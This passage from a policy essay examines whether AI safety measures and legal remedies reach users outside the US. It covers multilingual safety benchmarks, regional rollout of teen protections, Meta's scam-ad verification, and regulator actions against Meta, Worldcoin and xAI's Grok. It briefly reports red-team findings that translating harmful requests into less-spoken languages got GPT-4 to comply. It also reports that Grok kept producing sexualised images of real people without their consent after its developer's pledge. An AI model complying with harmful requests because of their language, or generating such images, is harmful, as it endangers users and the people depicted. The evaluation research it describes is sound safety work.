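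Corley's forum decision will come first, and its effect on later cases depends partly on who wins. If she dismisses the suits, the plaintiffs can appeal at once, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, could set a rule for every federal judge in the state. If she keeps them, OpenAI normally has to wait until the case ends to appeal, so a win for the Canadians might remain one judge's opinion for years, although other judges could follow it.

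Corley could attach conditions to a dismissal that would still help the families, like the promises Shiley made in the heart-valve cases. The most valuable condition would require OpenAI to bring the employees who reviewed the account to testify in British Columbia.

If the cases stay where they are, the judge could still apply British Columbia's wrongful death rules, which would take away most of what the families hoped to gain by moving the cases there. For claimants from poorer countries, her choice of law may matter more than the ruling on where the cases are heard.

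A final award in one of the Kenyan cases would test whether plaintiffs can get compensation by suing outside the company's home country. If Meta paid the award, or a Californian judge enforced it, lawyers in Nairobi would have a reason to bring claims against AI developers that use contractors there.

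## Whether safety measures reach countries where companies are not sued

Esi, the trader in Kumasi whose kidneys failed, will probably never collect damages from the chatbot's developer. But she would have been safer if lawsuits elsewhere had led the company to fix the fault before she asked her question. In the worked example, the company protected people abroad only if doing so cost little more than protecting the large market alone. AI companies don't publish these costs, but outsiders can see how the same model answers in different languages and where a new safety feature is released first.

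### Which measures a company can confine to one country

Safety training is the hardest measure to limit to countries where companies are sued, because everyone who uses the same version of a model gets the same training. A company that wanted a careful model for California and a careless one for Ghana would have to maintain both. But the careful model may still protect Ghanaians less well than Californians. Most safety training is in English, and a model trained to warn about ibuprofen in English may not do so in Twi, the main language of Kumasi. A company can leave Twi speakers out by not paying for Twi examples and testers.

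Companies can vary the protections around a model, such as filters that check each answer or standing instructions that tell the model how to behave, more easily than the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how the model responded to clearly harmful requests. With the safety instructions Anthropic adds on its own website, 99.53% of answers were harmless. Without any instructions, which is how outside developers receive the model, 94.67% were harmless. The failure rate was about eleven times as high without the instructions, although Anthropic graded strictly and left out some of the filters it normally uses. These figures compare products rather than countries, but someone in Accra who uses a local start-up's health app depends on whatever instructions the start-up wrote.

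Age checks and parental controls are part of a user's account, and a company usually knows which country the account is in, so it can launch them in only one country. A list of crisis helplines needs an entry for each country, but it costs little to maintain. ChatGPT and Gemini can suggest helplines for the country where a user appears to be.

Human reviewers have to read the user's language and recognize local threats. To report a threat, they also need to know which police force to call and whether it will respond. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* raises the possibility of involving the police in rare cases where a user under 18 is in acute distress. In a country that treats attempted suicide as a crime, calling the police could make things worse. A company may therefore leave out a safety measure abroad for reasons other than carelessness.

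### How the same models behave in different languages

In late 2023, researchers got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests 79% of the time by using less widely spoken languages, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). The best models now do far better, but the gap between languages varies greatly by model.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) ran tests in ten African languages, including Twi, Swahili, Hausa and Amharic. It used xAI's Grok 3 to generate safe and unsafe requests set in countries where people speak these languages, and native speakers checked the translations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the answers from 0 to 100.

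| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap was about 2 points for the best model and 44 for the worst. The grader may have been biased toward GPT-5.6 Luna because the same company made both, but that would not explain the difference between Gemini and Llama. A start-up with little money might choose Gemma or Llama because they are open-weight models, which it can run without paying the developer.

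*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that even open models need not be less safe in other languages than in English. It tested models on 200 harmful English requests and on translations of them into as many as 60 languages. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS 20B complied with less than 1% of the requests both in English and in translation, although GPT-OSS also refused almost a third of harmless requests. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the requests in English but with 13.7% in translation.

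Most other recent tests found modest gaps:

- Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a joint exercise by government bodies from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and human reviewers checked the answers. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result.
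- Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares English with a sample that adds Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. For the twelve models that Naphade could judge on their own answers, the average safety score fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. English prompts made up a quarter of the larger sample, so the gap between English and the other languages was nearer 0.04. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a filter blocked every harmful prompt in all four languages before the model saw it.
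- *RedVox* (2026) covers models that take spoken requests in five languages. They gave unsafe answers 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The rate for Google's and OpenAI's models was at most 3.1%.
- The *Translational Note* experiment on Llama 3.1 8B found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 among 375 answers in five other languages, including Swahili and Bengali. Software did both the translating and the grading.

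Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much larger gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. This is weak evidence, because Faruna used only 14 prompts per language and worded the English ones bluntly but framed many of the others as stories or history. The grading program also searched for English refusal phrases, so it could have missed a refusal in Yoruba.

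Results from different tests are hard to combine. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that a Qwen model gave unsafe answers 49.5% of the time to prompts about South Asian society in 12 of the region's languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found a rate under 1% for the Qwen model they tested, but the two studies used different model versions, prompts and definitions of "unsafe".

These tests also mostly measure whether a model helps someone who wants to do harm, whereas Esi needed a correct answer to an innocent question. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to assist with harmful requests only because their answers were garbled. A garbled answer about ibuprofen would not have protected Esi. The model was also unlikely to refuse her question. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, and the highest refusal rate for any model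 in any language was 2%, for GPT-4o in Zulu. For ordinary users, the language-quality scores in the table are therefore more worrying than the safety scores.

Developers' own tests could miss these problems. Anthropic tests harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and the results above combine all seven. None of these is among AfriGuard's ten languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of an earlier model, describes the differences among the seven languages as minimal.

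Lawsuits may have little to do with these gaps. Models tend to do worst in languages with the least training text. Many people in Ghana, Kenya and India use chatbots in English, and they benefit from English safety training even though no court in their own country has made a developer pay damages.

### Where safety features became available first

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the next month, as Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls* reported. The controls let parents set quiet hours and notify them if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.

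On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which users were under 18 to apply stricter settings to them. EU users had to wait because of regional requirements (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). In August, OpenAI started placing anyone it believed to be under 18 in a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, which limits violent and sexual roleplay, among other things. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) linked the launch to a string of lawsuits over deaths and other harm among young people.

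| Company and measure | What came before | Where it applied first | Later extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, parental controls | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Worldwide, September 2025 | None needed |
| OpenAI, age prediction | Seven more US lawsuits, November 2025 | Outside the EU, January 2026 | EU promised within weeks |
| Character.AI, no open-ended chat for under-18s | Suits in several US states, 2024 and 2025 | Whole platform, November 2025 | None needed |
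| Meta, Instagram accounts with stricter settings for teenagers | Suits by more than 40 US states, October 2023 | US, Canada, Britain and Australia, September 2024 | EU later in 2024, other countries from January 2025 |
| Meta, parental controls for AI characters | US federal inquiry, September 2025 | Planned for the same four countries, in English | Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide in January 2026 |
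| xAI, limits on sexualized images of real people | Action by national authorities, including blocks on Grok, January 2026 | Some limits worldwide, others only where such images are illegal | None announced at the time |

American lawsuits probably hastened several of these changes, but dates alone can't show it, because companies were under other pressures at the same time. The US Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about chatbots and children in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. The lawsuits, the inquiry and the law also brought bad publicity, which companies want to avoid everywhere.

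Character.AI and Meta took chatbots away from teenagers worldwide. Meta introduced its new Instagram settings in stages, but they reached most of the world after a delay of only about four months. xAI used a user's location to decide which images Grok would make, which is closer to what the economic model predicts.

Users in large jurisdictions don't always get safety measures first. ChatGPT's age prediction was available to teenagers in Ghana before those in Germany. In 2017, Facebook launched software for detecting suicidal posts in most of the world, but not in the EU because of privacy law. YouTube began estimating viewers' ages in the United States in August 2025, after using the method in other markets.

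Safety measures also protect people less than their availability suggests. Parental controls don't help a child whose parents don't know about them, and a program that estimates users' ages from their writing may be less accurate in Twi than in English.

### Scam advertisements that moved abroad

The best evidence of a company deliberately limiting a safety measure to some countries comes from Meta's advertising business. Carrier Management (2025) carried a Reuters investigation of internal documents about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, Meta could check the identity of every advertiser in any country within six weeks. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided to do it only where the law required it.

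Taiwan required advertiser verification in 2024 and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, and the company complied. Singapore also requires verification. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in these markets by as much as 29%. But when an advertiser could not reach people in Taiwan, Meta's system showed its advertisements more often in the other countries it had chosen. According to one document, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would move too.

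In an account published by Taipei Times (2025), a reporter who bought test scam advertisements could not target Taiwan or Singapore, but could target the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil. Taiwan's 23 million people therefore had a protection that Americans lacked. A specific rule backed by large fines had done more to protect people than the size of the American market or the risk of being sued there.

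Meta denies that it has tried to stall regulation. Its spokesman said verification was only one of many measures and user reports of scams had halved worldwide in a year.

The earlier worked example left out this kind of displacement. There, protecting only the large market prevented $100 million of harm and left $900 million. If half of the prevented harm had moved abroad, $950 million would have remained, and people abroad would have been worse off than with no safety measure. Harm can move this way when a criminal chooses the victims, but it would not with a fault like the one in Esi's case, because correcting drug advice in California doesn't produce more bad advice in Ghana.

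### Earlier products

Facebook's staffing before 2021 shows how unevenly a company can distribute human review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), a leaked summary from 2020 put 84% of the company's work against misinformation in the United States and 16% in the rest of the world. Other accounts of the leak give 87% and 13%. Ranking Digital Rights (2021) describes the 87% as a share of the budget, but National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) describes the 13% as staff hours. The figures probably refer to hours, since *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a total of 3.2 million hours. About 90% of users lived outside the United States. Facebook said the figures left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

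When the company ranked countries for protection during elections, size and political importance seem to have mattered more than legal risk. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that it put Brazil and India in the top group with the United States. Germany and Indonesia were in the second group, and most of the world was in the last.

For years, carmakers have sold cars in poorer countries that are less safe than the ones they sell in richer countries. In 2014, Global NCAP, a charity that runs crash tests, tested the basic versions of five popular small cars in India, including a Ford, a Hyundai and a Volkswagen. None had airbags, and all scored zero stars for protecting adults. In 2016, it crashed a Nissan Tsuru, then on sale in Mexico, into a Nissan Versa from the United States. A driver in the Tsuru would probably have died. In a 2020 test in South Africa, a new Nissan pickup made for the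 African market hit a used one built for Europe, and a driver in the African model would probably have died too.

Decades of American product liability suits had not led manufacturers to put airbags in those cars. Publicity and local rules did more. Volkswagen made airbags standard on the Indian Polo after the 2014 test, Nissan announced the end of the Tsuru just before the 2016 one, and India later made crash tests and airbags compulsory. Price explains part of the gap, since these were cheap models and an airbag adds to the cost of every car. Human review and some filters similarly add to the cost of running AI models.

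Companies have also exported pesticides they could not sell at home, such as the DBCP that Nicaraguan banana workers used. Public Eye and Unearthed, two investigative groups, found from official records that in 2018 companies planned to export more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides banned on EU farms. By 2024, the figure was nearly 122,000 tonnes. Some of these exports went to rich countries, including the United States, and not only to places with weak courts. The EU's bans on use did not stop EU factories from making the chemicals, and companies could sell the same product abroad.

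### When one market's rules changed products everywhere

The Brussels Effect, as Bradford described it in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, requires a product that is hard to split into separate versions for different markets, a market too large to abandon, capable and strict regulators, and a regulated activity that is hard to move elsewhere.

Apple has made some legally required changes worldwide and limited others to the places that required them. The EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple put one in its new iPhones worldwide in 2023 because making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient. But when EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores, it allowed them only in the EU, and later in Japan, which had passed its own law. Apple could limit this change by region because software can check where a user lives.

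Companies also responded differently to the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers everywhere. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, so the law did not cover them. Facebook still promised everyone the same privacy settings.

Two studies measured the GDPR's effect more systematically. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law took effect and six months after. Even sites the law did not cover reduced their connections to outside technology companies, many of which collect personal data. Jens Frankenreiter studied the privacy policies of American online services and found that many gave Europeans rights they did not give Americans. These results are compatible, since a website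 may find it simplest to remove a tracker for everyone but can easily give only Europeans a legal right to demand their data.

Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both California's law on frontier models and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and under it outside experts test models for severe risks before release. People in Kenya use the same weights, so they also benefit if a test leads Anthropic to retrain or delay a model. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, warn that the same AI system can face strict scrutiny in one country and almost none in another. People in the second country still benefit from the scrutiny in the first if the developer responds by changing the model itself, but not if it changes only a local setting.

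All of these examples concern rules about what a company must do. A damages award only requires the company to pay, so it can more easily respond with insurance or a new contract. Lawsuits therefore probably spread protection less far than the Brussels Effect would suggest.

### Which measures are likely to spread

The case that safety measures spread to other countries is strongest for those built into a model through training. Developers have much the same reason to keep a single version as Apple had with its charging port, and English speakers in Accra and California use the same model. For people who use other languages, the case depends on the developer. OpenAI's best model nearly closed the safety gap in AfriGuard's languages, while several open models did not, even though their developers could also be sued in large markets.

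Filters may or may not reach countries where companies are not sued. The filters in front of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 worked in every language Naphade tried, but the only languages tested were Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese and English. xAI has also shown that a company can apply a filter in some places and not others.

Age checks and parental controls have mostly spread to other countries within months. Once a company has built them for California, extending them costs little unless local law makes it difficult. Helplines are similarly cheap to extend.

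Human review and police reports are the least likely to spread, because each country needs its own staff and contacts. The figures for Facebook's hours are old and concern misinformation, but chatbot companies face the same costs for reviewers who read Amharic or Twi. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI's reviewers saw the danger and its managers did not act on it. If a conversation is in a language that no reviewer reads, the company might not even notice the danger.

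### A comparison that could settle the question

Researchers could test spillover by asking the same models the same questions before and after a major lawsuit. They would need users in places where the company expects to be sued, such as California, and in places where it doesn't, such as Kenya. Asking in both English and Swahili in Kenya would help separate the effect of location from that of language. They would also need a comparison topic that nobody had sued over, because models improve for many other reasons.

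Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suit concerns self-harm and the comparison topic is drug advice. In California, the share of safe answers rises from 80% to 95% for self-harm and from 70% to 75% for drugs. The estimated effect of the suit is 15 − 5, or 10 percentage points. If both topics improve by 5 points in Swahili in Kenya, the estimated effect for Swahili speakers there is zero. If the estimated effect for English speakers in Kenya is also 10 points, the difference is due to language rather than country.

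The design would miss some of the effect if a company sued over self-harm also improved its answers about drugs for fear of being sued over those too. New laws often arrive at about the same time as lawsuits, so researchers would need several suits on different topics to separate the effects of the two. Native speakers should grade the answers because software often misclassifies garbled answers as safe.

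A lawsuit over ChatGPT's drug advice may already provide a suitable case. The parents who brought it blame ChatGPT for their daughter's fatal epilepsy medication schedule, and a verdict or large settlement would give OpenAI a strong reason to improve such advice. To find out whether the improvement reached someone like Esi, researchers would have to record ChatGPT's answers in English and Twi before the case ends, because companies withdraw old models and nobody can test them afterward.

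## What regulators and governments can do in place of individual lawsuits

Ghana's government can act without waiting for Esi to sue. Regulator-led action is enforcement by a public authority, such as a fine, an order or a lawsuit, that does not require a claim by an injured person. An official in Accra could ask the chatbot the ibuprofen question in English and Twi, and act on a bad answer before anyone took the pills.

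A regulator also avoids most of the barriers Esi would face. It never accepted the terms of use, so the San Francisco clause and the $100 cap do not bind it. It applies its own country's law at home, so no American judge can send the case elsewhere. It can treat ten thousand small injuries as one case. Where its statute allows, it can also demand the company's test records and fine the company for refusing.

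It is harder for a regulator to collect a fine than for Esi to collect damages. She could ask a Californian judge to enforce a Ghanaian award, but courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines, and California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties. If the company has no property in Ghana, the regulator gets the money only if the company chooses to pay. The regulator's main leverage is then its power to block the product.

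### Nigeria's three fines against Meta

In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer agency, the FCCPC, fined Meta $220 million. DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024) lists accusations that Meta abused a dominant position and shared Nigerians' personal data without permission. The FCCPC also said that Meta treated Nigerians worse than users in other countries. Nigeria's data protection and advertising regulators also fined Meta, bringing the total to nearly $290 million, according to Nairametrics' *FCCPC reacts to Meta’s threat of exiting Nigeria over $220 million fine* (2025).

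Meta appealed to a specialist tribunal, which on 25 April 2025 sided with the FCCPC on nearly every contested issue (FCCPC, 2025). Meta then warned an appeals court that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram to Nigerians to avoid enforcement, according to Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns*. WhatsApp, also owned by Meta, argued that the FCCPC had misunderstood how the service works and that the service could not run without Meta's infrastructure, according to Leadership's *$220m fine judgement will affect our services in Nigeria*. The FCCPC replied that leaving would not cancel what Meta owed, and called the threat a calculated attempt to turn the public against the regulator.

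Meta stayed in Nigeria despite threatening to leave over the $220 million fine. The payment deadline passed in June 2025, and two months later neither side would say whether Meta had paid (Techpoint Africa, *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*, 2025). By September 2026, the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement (Africa Intelligence, *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine*, 2026), which suggests that most or all of the fine was still unpaid.

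The data protection case shows that a regulator can give up its orders in a settlement. After a 17-month investigation, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025. It also ordered the company to get users' express consent before using their data for targeted advertising, to stop sending data abroad without approval and to stop collecting data about people who had no account. Meta challenged the orders in court. In October 2025, the commission agreed to set them all aside, and Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to follow data protection rules that already applied to it.

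The terms became public only in April 2026, when the newspaper Premium Times obtained them. Its article, *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (allAfrica, 2026), concluded that Meta had to pay nothing except the commission's legal fees. The commission disputes this. It told TheNigeriaLawyer that Meta had paid part of the fine to the government and that the rest had become joint projects, such as awareness campaigns on Facebook and translations of the data protection law into local languages. It has not disclosed how much Meta paid. An association of privacy lawyers has threatened to sue the commission to restore the full fine.

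In June 2026, a federal judge in Lagos struck down the advertising regulator's fine of 60 billion naira, finding that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing (Business Hallmark, *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*). If Meta has paid none of the $220 million, Nigeria has collected at most $32.8 million of the $290 million it imposed, or about 11%, and probably much less.

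The only award to Nigerian users came from a private lawsuit. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an advocacy group and five individuals sued Meta in Lagos over advertising profiles and won in September 2026, 254 days after filing. They had asked for $200 million and were awarded $100,000 between them. The judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made the profiling necessary, and gave the company eight weeks to show that its Nigerian operations complied with the law. Meta can appeal. The applicants had prepared their case within two months of the commission's settlement, and they won findings on consent and foreign transfers similar to those the commission had abandoned.

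### Kenya's case against Worldcoin

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to let them prove online that they are human. In 2023, it offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth about $50 for a scan, and hundreds of thousands accepted. The government halted the scans that August. In September, Kenya's data protection commissioner found the companies running the project liable for breaching the right to privacy (CIPIT, a law and technology centre in Nairobi), and officials cancelled Worldcoin's registration (Nation, a Kenyan newspaper). Prosecutors closed a criminal case in June 2024, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

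None of this removed the scans from Worldcoin's servers. The Katiba Institute, the Kenyan rights group that is also suing Meta over the killing in Ethiopia, asked the High Court to order the scans deleted in a case that included the commissioner among the respondents (*Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, High Court of Kenya, 2025). In May 2025, the judge barred Worldcoin from collecting more data without a proper risk assessment or with consent induced by cryptocurrency. She also gave it seven days to delete the data it held, under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner confirmed the deletion in January 2026, more than eight months later (Dawan Africa, *Worldcoin confirms deletion of Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*, 2026).

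Kenyans had their data deleted but received no compensation. The case also shows that a regulator and a private group can need each other, since the group obtained the order and the commissioner had the authority to check that the company obeyed it.

### Brazil's order on AI training

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train AI models or face a fine of 50,000 reais, then about $9,000, for each day it failed to comply. Meta complied and suspended its generative AI tools in the country. At the end of August, the authority let the training resume under a plan in which Meta would notify users, make it easier for them to object, and exclude the accounts of under-18s.

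Defying the authority for a full year would have cost Meta only about $3.3 million in daily fines, so the fine can hardly explain why it obeyed. Meta wanted the posts of about 100 million Brazilian Facebook users and wanted to sell AI products in Brazil for many years. Continued defiance could have put both at risk.

The order is still an imperfect precedent for physical injuries. The authority could object to the training because the posts were Brazilians' personal data. But a model that gives Brazilians bad medical advice may have learned it from American websites, so a health or consumer regulator would need a different legal basis.

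### How Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, on 10 and 11 January (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). When Fortune (2026) asked Grok's developer, xAI, about the blocks, the company replied only "Legacy Media Lies" by email.

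X changed its position within days. It announced limits for all users on editing images of real people, and said it would block all images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after a meeting in which X gave assurances about following Malaysian law. The Malaysian regulator had received only 17 complaints (The Star, *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)*, 2026) and had hired lawyers to begin legal proceedings (The Sun, *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*, 2026). Indonesia lifted its block on about 1 February, after X committed in writing to specific improvements (GDN Online).

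The two governments were only partly responsible for the worldwide limits. California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and 28 civil society groups had asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores, according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). American and European pressure alone might have produced the same limits.

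Outsiders cannot easily check where the stricter limits apply because xAI did not name the places (The Jakarta Post, *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes but regulatory fight far from over*, 2026).

X's compliance with its promises is also in doubt. After the new limits took effect, reporters found that Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them even when told that the person had not consented (Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. These findings are weaker evidence about Indonesia and Malaysia, where X may have applied stricter blocks, but both governments restored access based on promises that needed later checking.

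### How large a market has to be

| Country | Approximate population | What the authorities did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 285 million | Blocked Grok, January 2026 | Written commitment after about three weeks |
| Nigeria | 230 million | Fined Meta about $290 million in total | One fine void, one reduced or waived, one under negotiation |
| Brazil | 210 million | Stopped Meta's AI training on posts, July 2024 | Notices and an easier way to object after two months |
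| Kenya | 55 million | Halted Worldcoin, 2023; court ordered deletion, 2025 | Deletion confirmed January 2026 |
| Malaysia | 35 million | Blocked Grok, January 2026 | Assurances after 12 days |

Population does not explain these results. Malaysia, with 35 million people, got a quick response, and Taiwan, with 23 million, got Meta to verify its advertisers. In February 2025, South Korea, with about 52 million, suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app over privacy, and the app returned in April after the company changed its policies. Nigeria has far more people than any of these countries but gave up most of what it had demanded in its data protection case.

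The more important question is whether leaving would cost the company more than obeying. Suppose a hypothetical company makes a profit of $50 million a year in a country and expects to stay for five years. Leaving to avoid a $220 million fine would cost it $250 million in profit, so it stays and pays. But if the regulator also orders changes that cost $10 million a year, staying would bring in only $200 million before the fine, so the company does better by leaving. An order to change the business permanently can therefore drive out a company that would have stayed and paid a single large fine.

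Poorer countries that want to regulate chatbots may have limited leverage over developers. Most new users in these countries choose free or cheap plans, so a developer that left might lose future customers but little or no current profit. Nigeria's government had more leverage over Facebook because it could threaten the company's advertising business there.

Threats to withdraw are not always bluffs. Press Council's *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025) complains that Meta has often used its market position to resist regulators, and Techpoint Africa noted that Meta had not carried out similar threats elsewhere. But in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. Dropping one feature costs less than leaving a country, and an AI developer could similarly stop its chatbot from giving medical answers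 in Ghana while keeping the rest of the service there.

A government that can reach a company's money or customers has more leverage over it. In August 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked X after it refused to remove certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. He also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X complied, paid about $5 million in fines and was back online after 39 days.

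No report of these actions mentions a payment from the authorities to the people affected. Any fines that companies paid went to the state, and the blocks raised no money. People who had already suffered losses would still have needed a lawsuit or another source of compensation.

### The Federal Trade Commission's power over harm abroad

A regulator in the company's home country can collect money from it most easily, but usually acts to protect people in that country. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a partial exception. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2006, Congress added section 5(a)(4), which extends the ban to foreign commerce if the practice is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or involves material conduct there. The FTC may use all its usual remedies in such cases, expressly including restitution to foreign victims.

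The provision fits Esi's case quite well. Her injury happened in Ghana, but the company trained and tested its model in San Francisco, which is probably material conduct. The FTC could argue that the company deceived users about the chatbot's safety. Or it could argue unfairness, which requires showing a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC would not need Esi as a plaintiff, and her terms of use with the company would not bind the agency.

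The FTC has used its cross-border powers mainly against fraud and misleading sales. In 2009, it sued Balls of Kryptonite, a California electronics seller, for leading British customers to believe it was a British company. In 2017, Western Union agreed to pay $586 million to settle charges by the FTC and the Justice Department over fraudsters' use of its money transfers. The resulting fund has repaid more than 100,000 people in the United States and abroad. There seems to be no public count of cases in which the FTC relied on section 5(a)(4) to help foreign victims, and no known case in which it did so against an AI developer.

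Getting restitution has also become harder. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had long used to seek money directly in federal court allows only injunctions. Unless a company has broken a specific FTC rule, the agency must now win an administrative order and then persuade a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Careless testing of a medical answer might not meet that standard.

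The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 may be more useful to foreign regulators as a way to get documents. It lets the FTC use its investigative powers on behalf of a foreign agency investigating practices similar to those the FTC polices. The FTC signed a cooperation agreement with Nigerian authorities in 2013, so Nigeria could ask it to demand a developer's test records. The FTC can refuse, and Congress's 2020 renewal of the law runs only until September 2027.

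### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They cite encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice, among other examples. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

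These officials enforce state law for the people of their states. A penalty would go to Iowa or Montana, and nobody in Ghana could claim a share. People abroad could still benefit if a court ordered OpenAI to change the model or if the company agreed to do so in a settlement. They would gain nothing if the company only changed its advertising or age checks in nine states.

The sums show how much easier it is to enforce the law at home. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17.1 billion child-safety settlement (Fortune, *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, 2026), nearly 78 times the FCCPC's $220 million fine. It also received a $567 million penalty in New Mexico that month (Fortune, *Meta hit with half-billion fine*, 2026). That is about $270 for each of New Mexico's roughly 2.1 million people, while the FCCPC's fine comes to about $1 per Nigerian. The cases concerned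 different conduct, but New Mexico is a much smaller market than Nigeria. Every other American state has to honor New Mexico's judgments, so Meta cannot escape one by leaving the state.

### Whether California's and New York's AI laws cover harm abroad

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition does not require the victims to be in the United States, so a disaster in Kenya could count.

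Esi's injury would not count. Even if the ibuprofen advice injured a thousand people, each would have been hurt in a separate conversation, and bad medical advice is not on the list.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law, but its reporting deadline is 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. It also doesn't require victims to be American, although it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Each state's attorney general enforces its law. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These maximums are very small for companies of this size. Injured people cannot sue under either law, wherever they live.

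Foreign regulators can still read what developers publish under these laws. If a company's published safety plan describes a test, an official in Nairobi can ask for the results and ask whether the company ran it in Swahili.

### Foreign governments as plaintiffs in American courts

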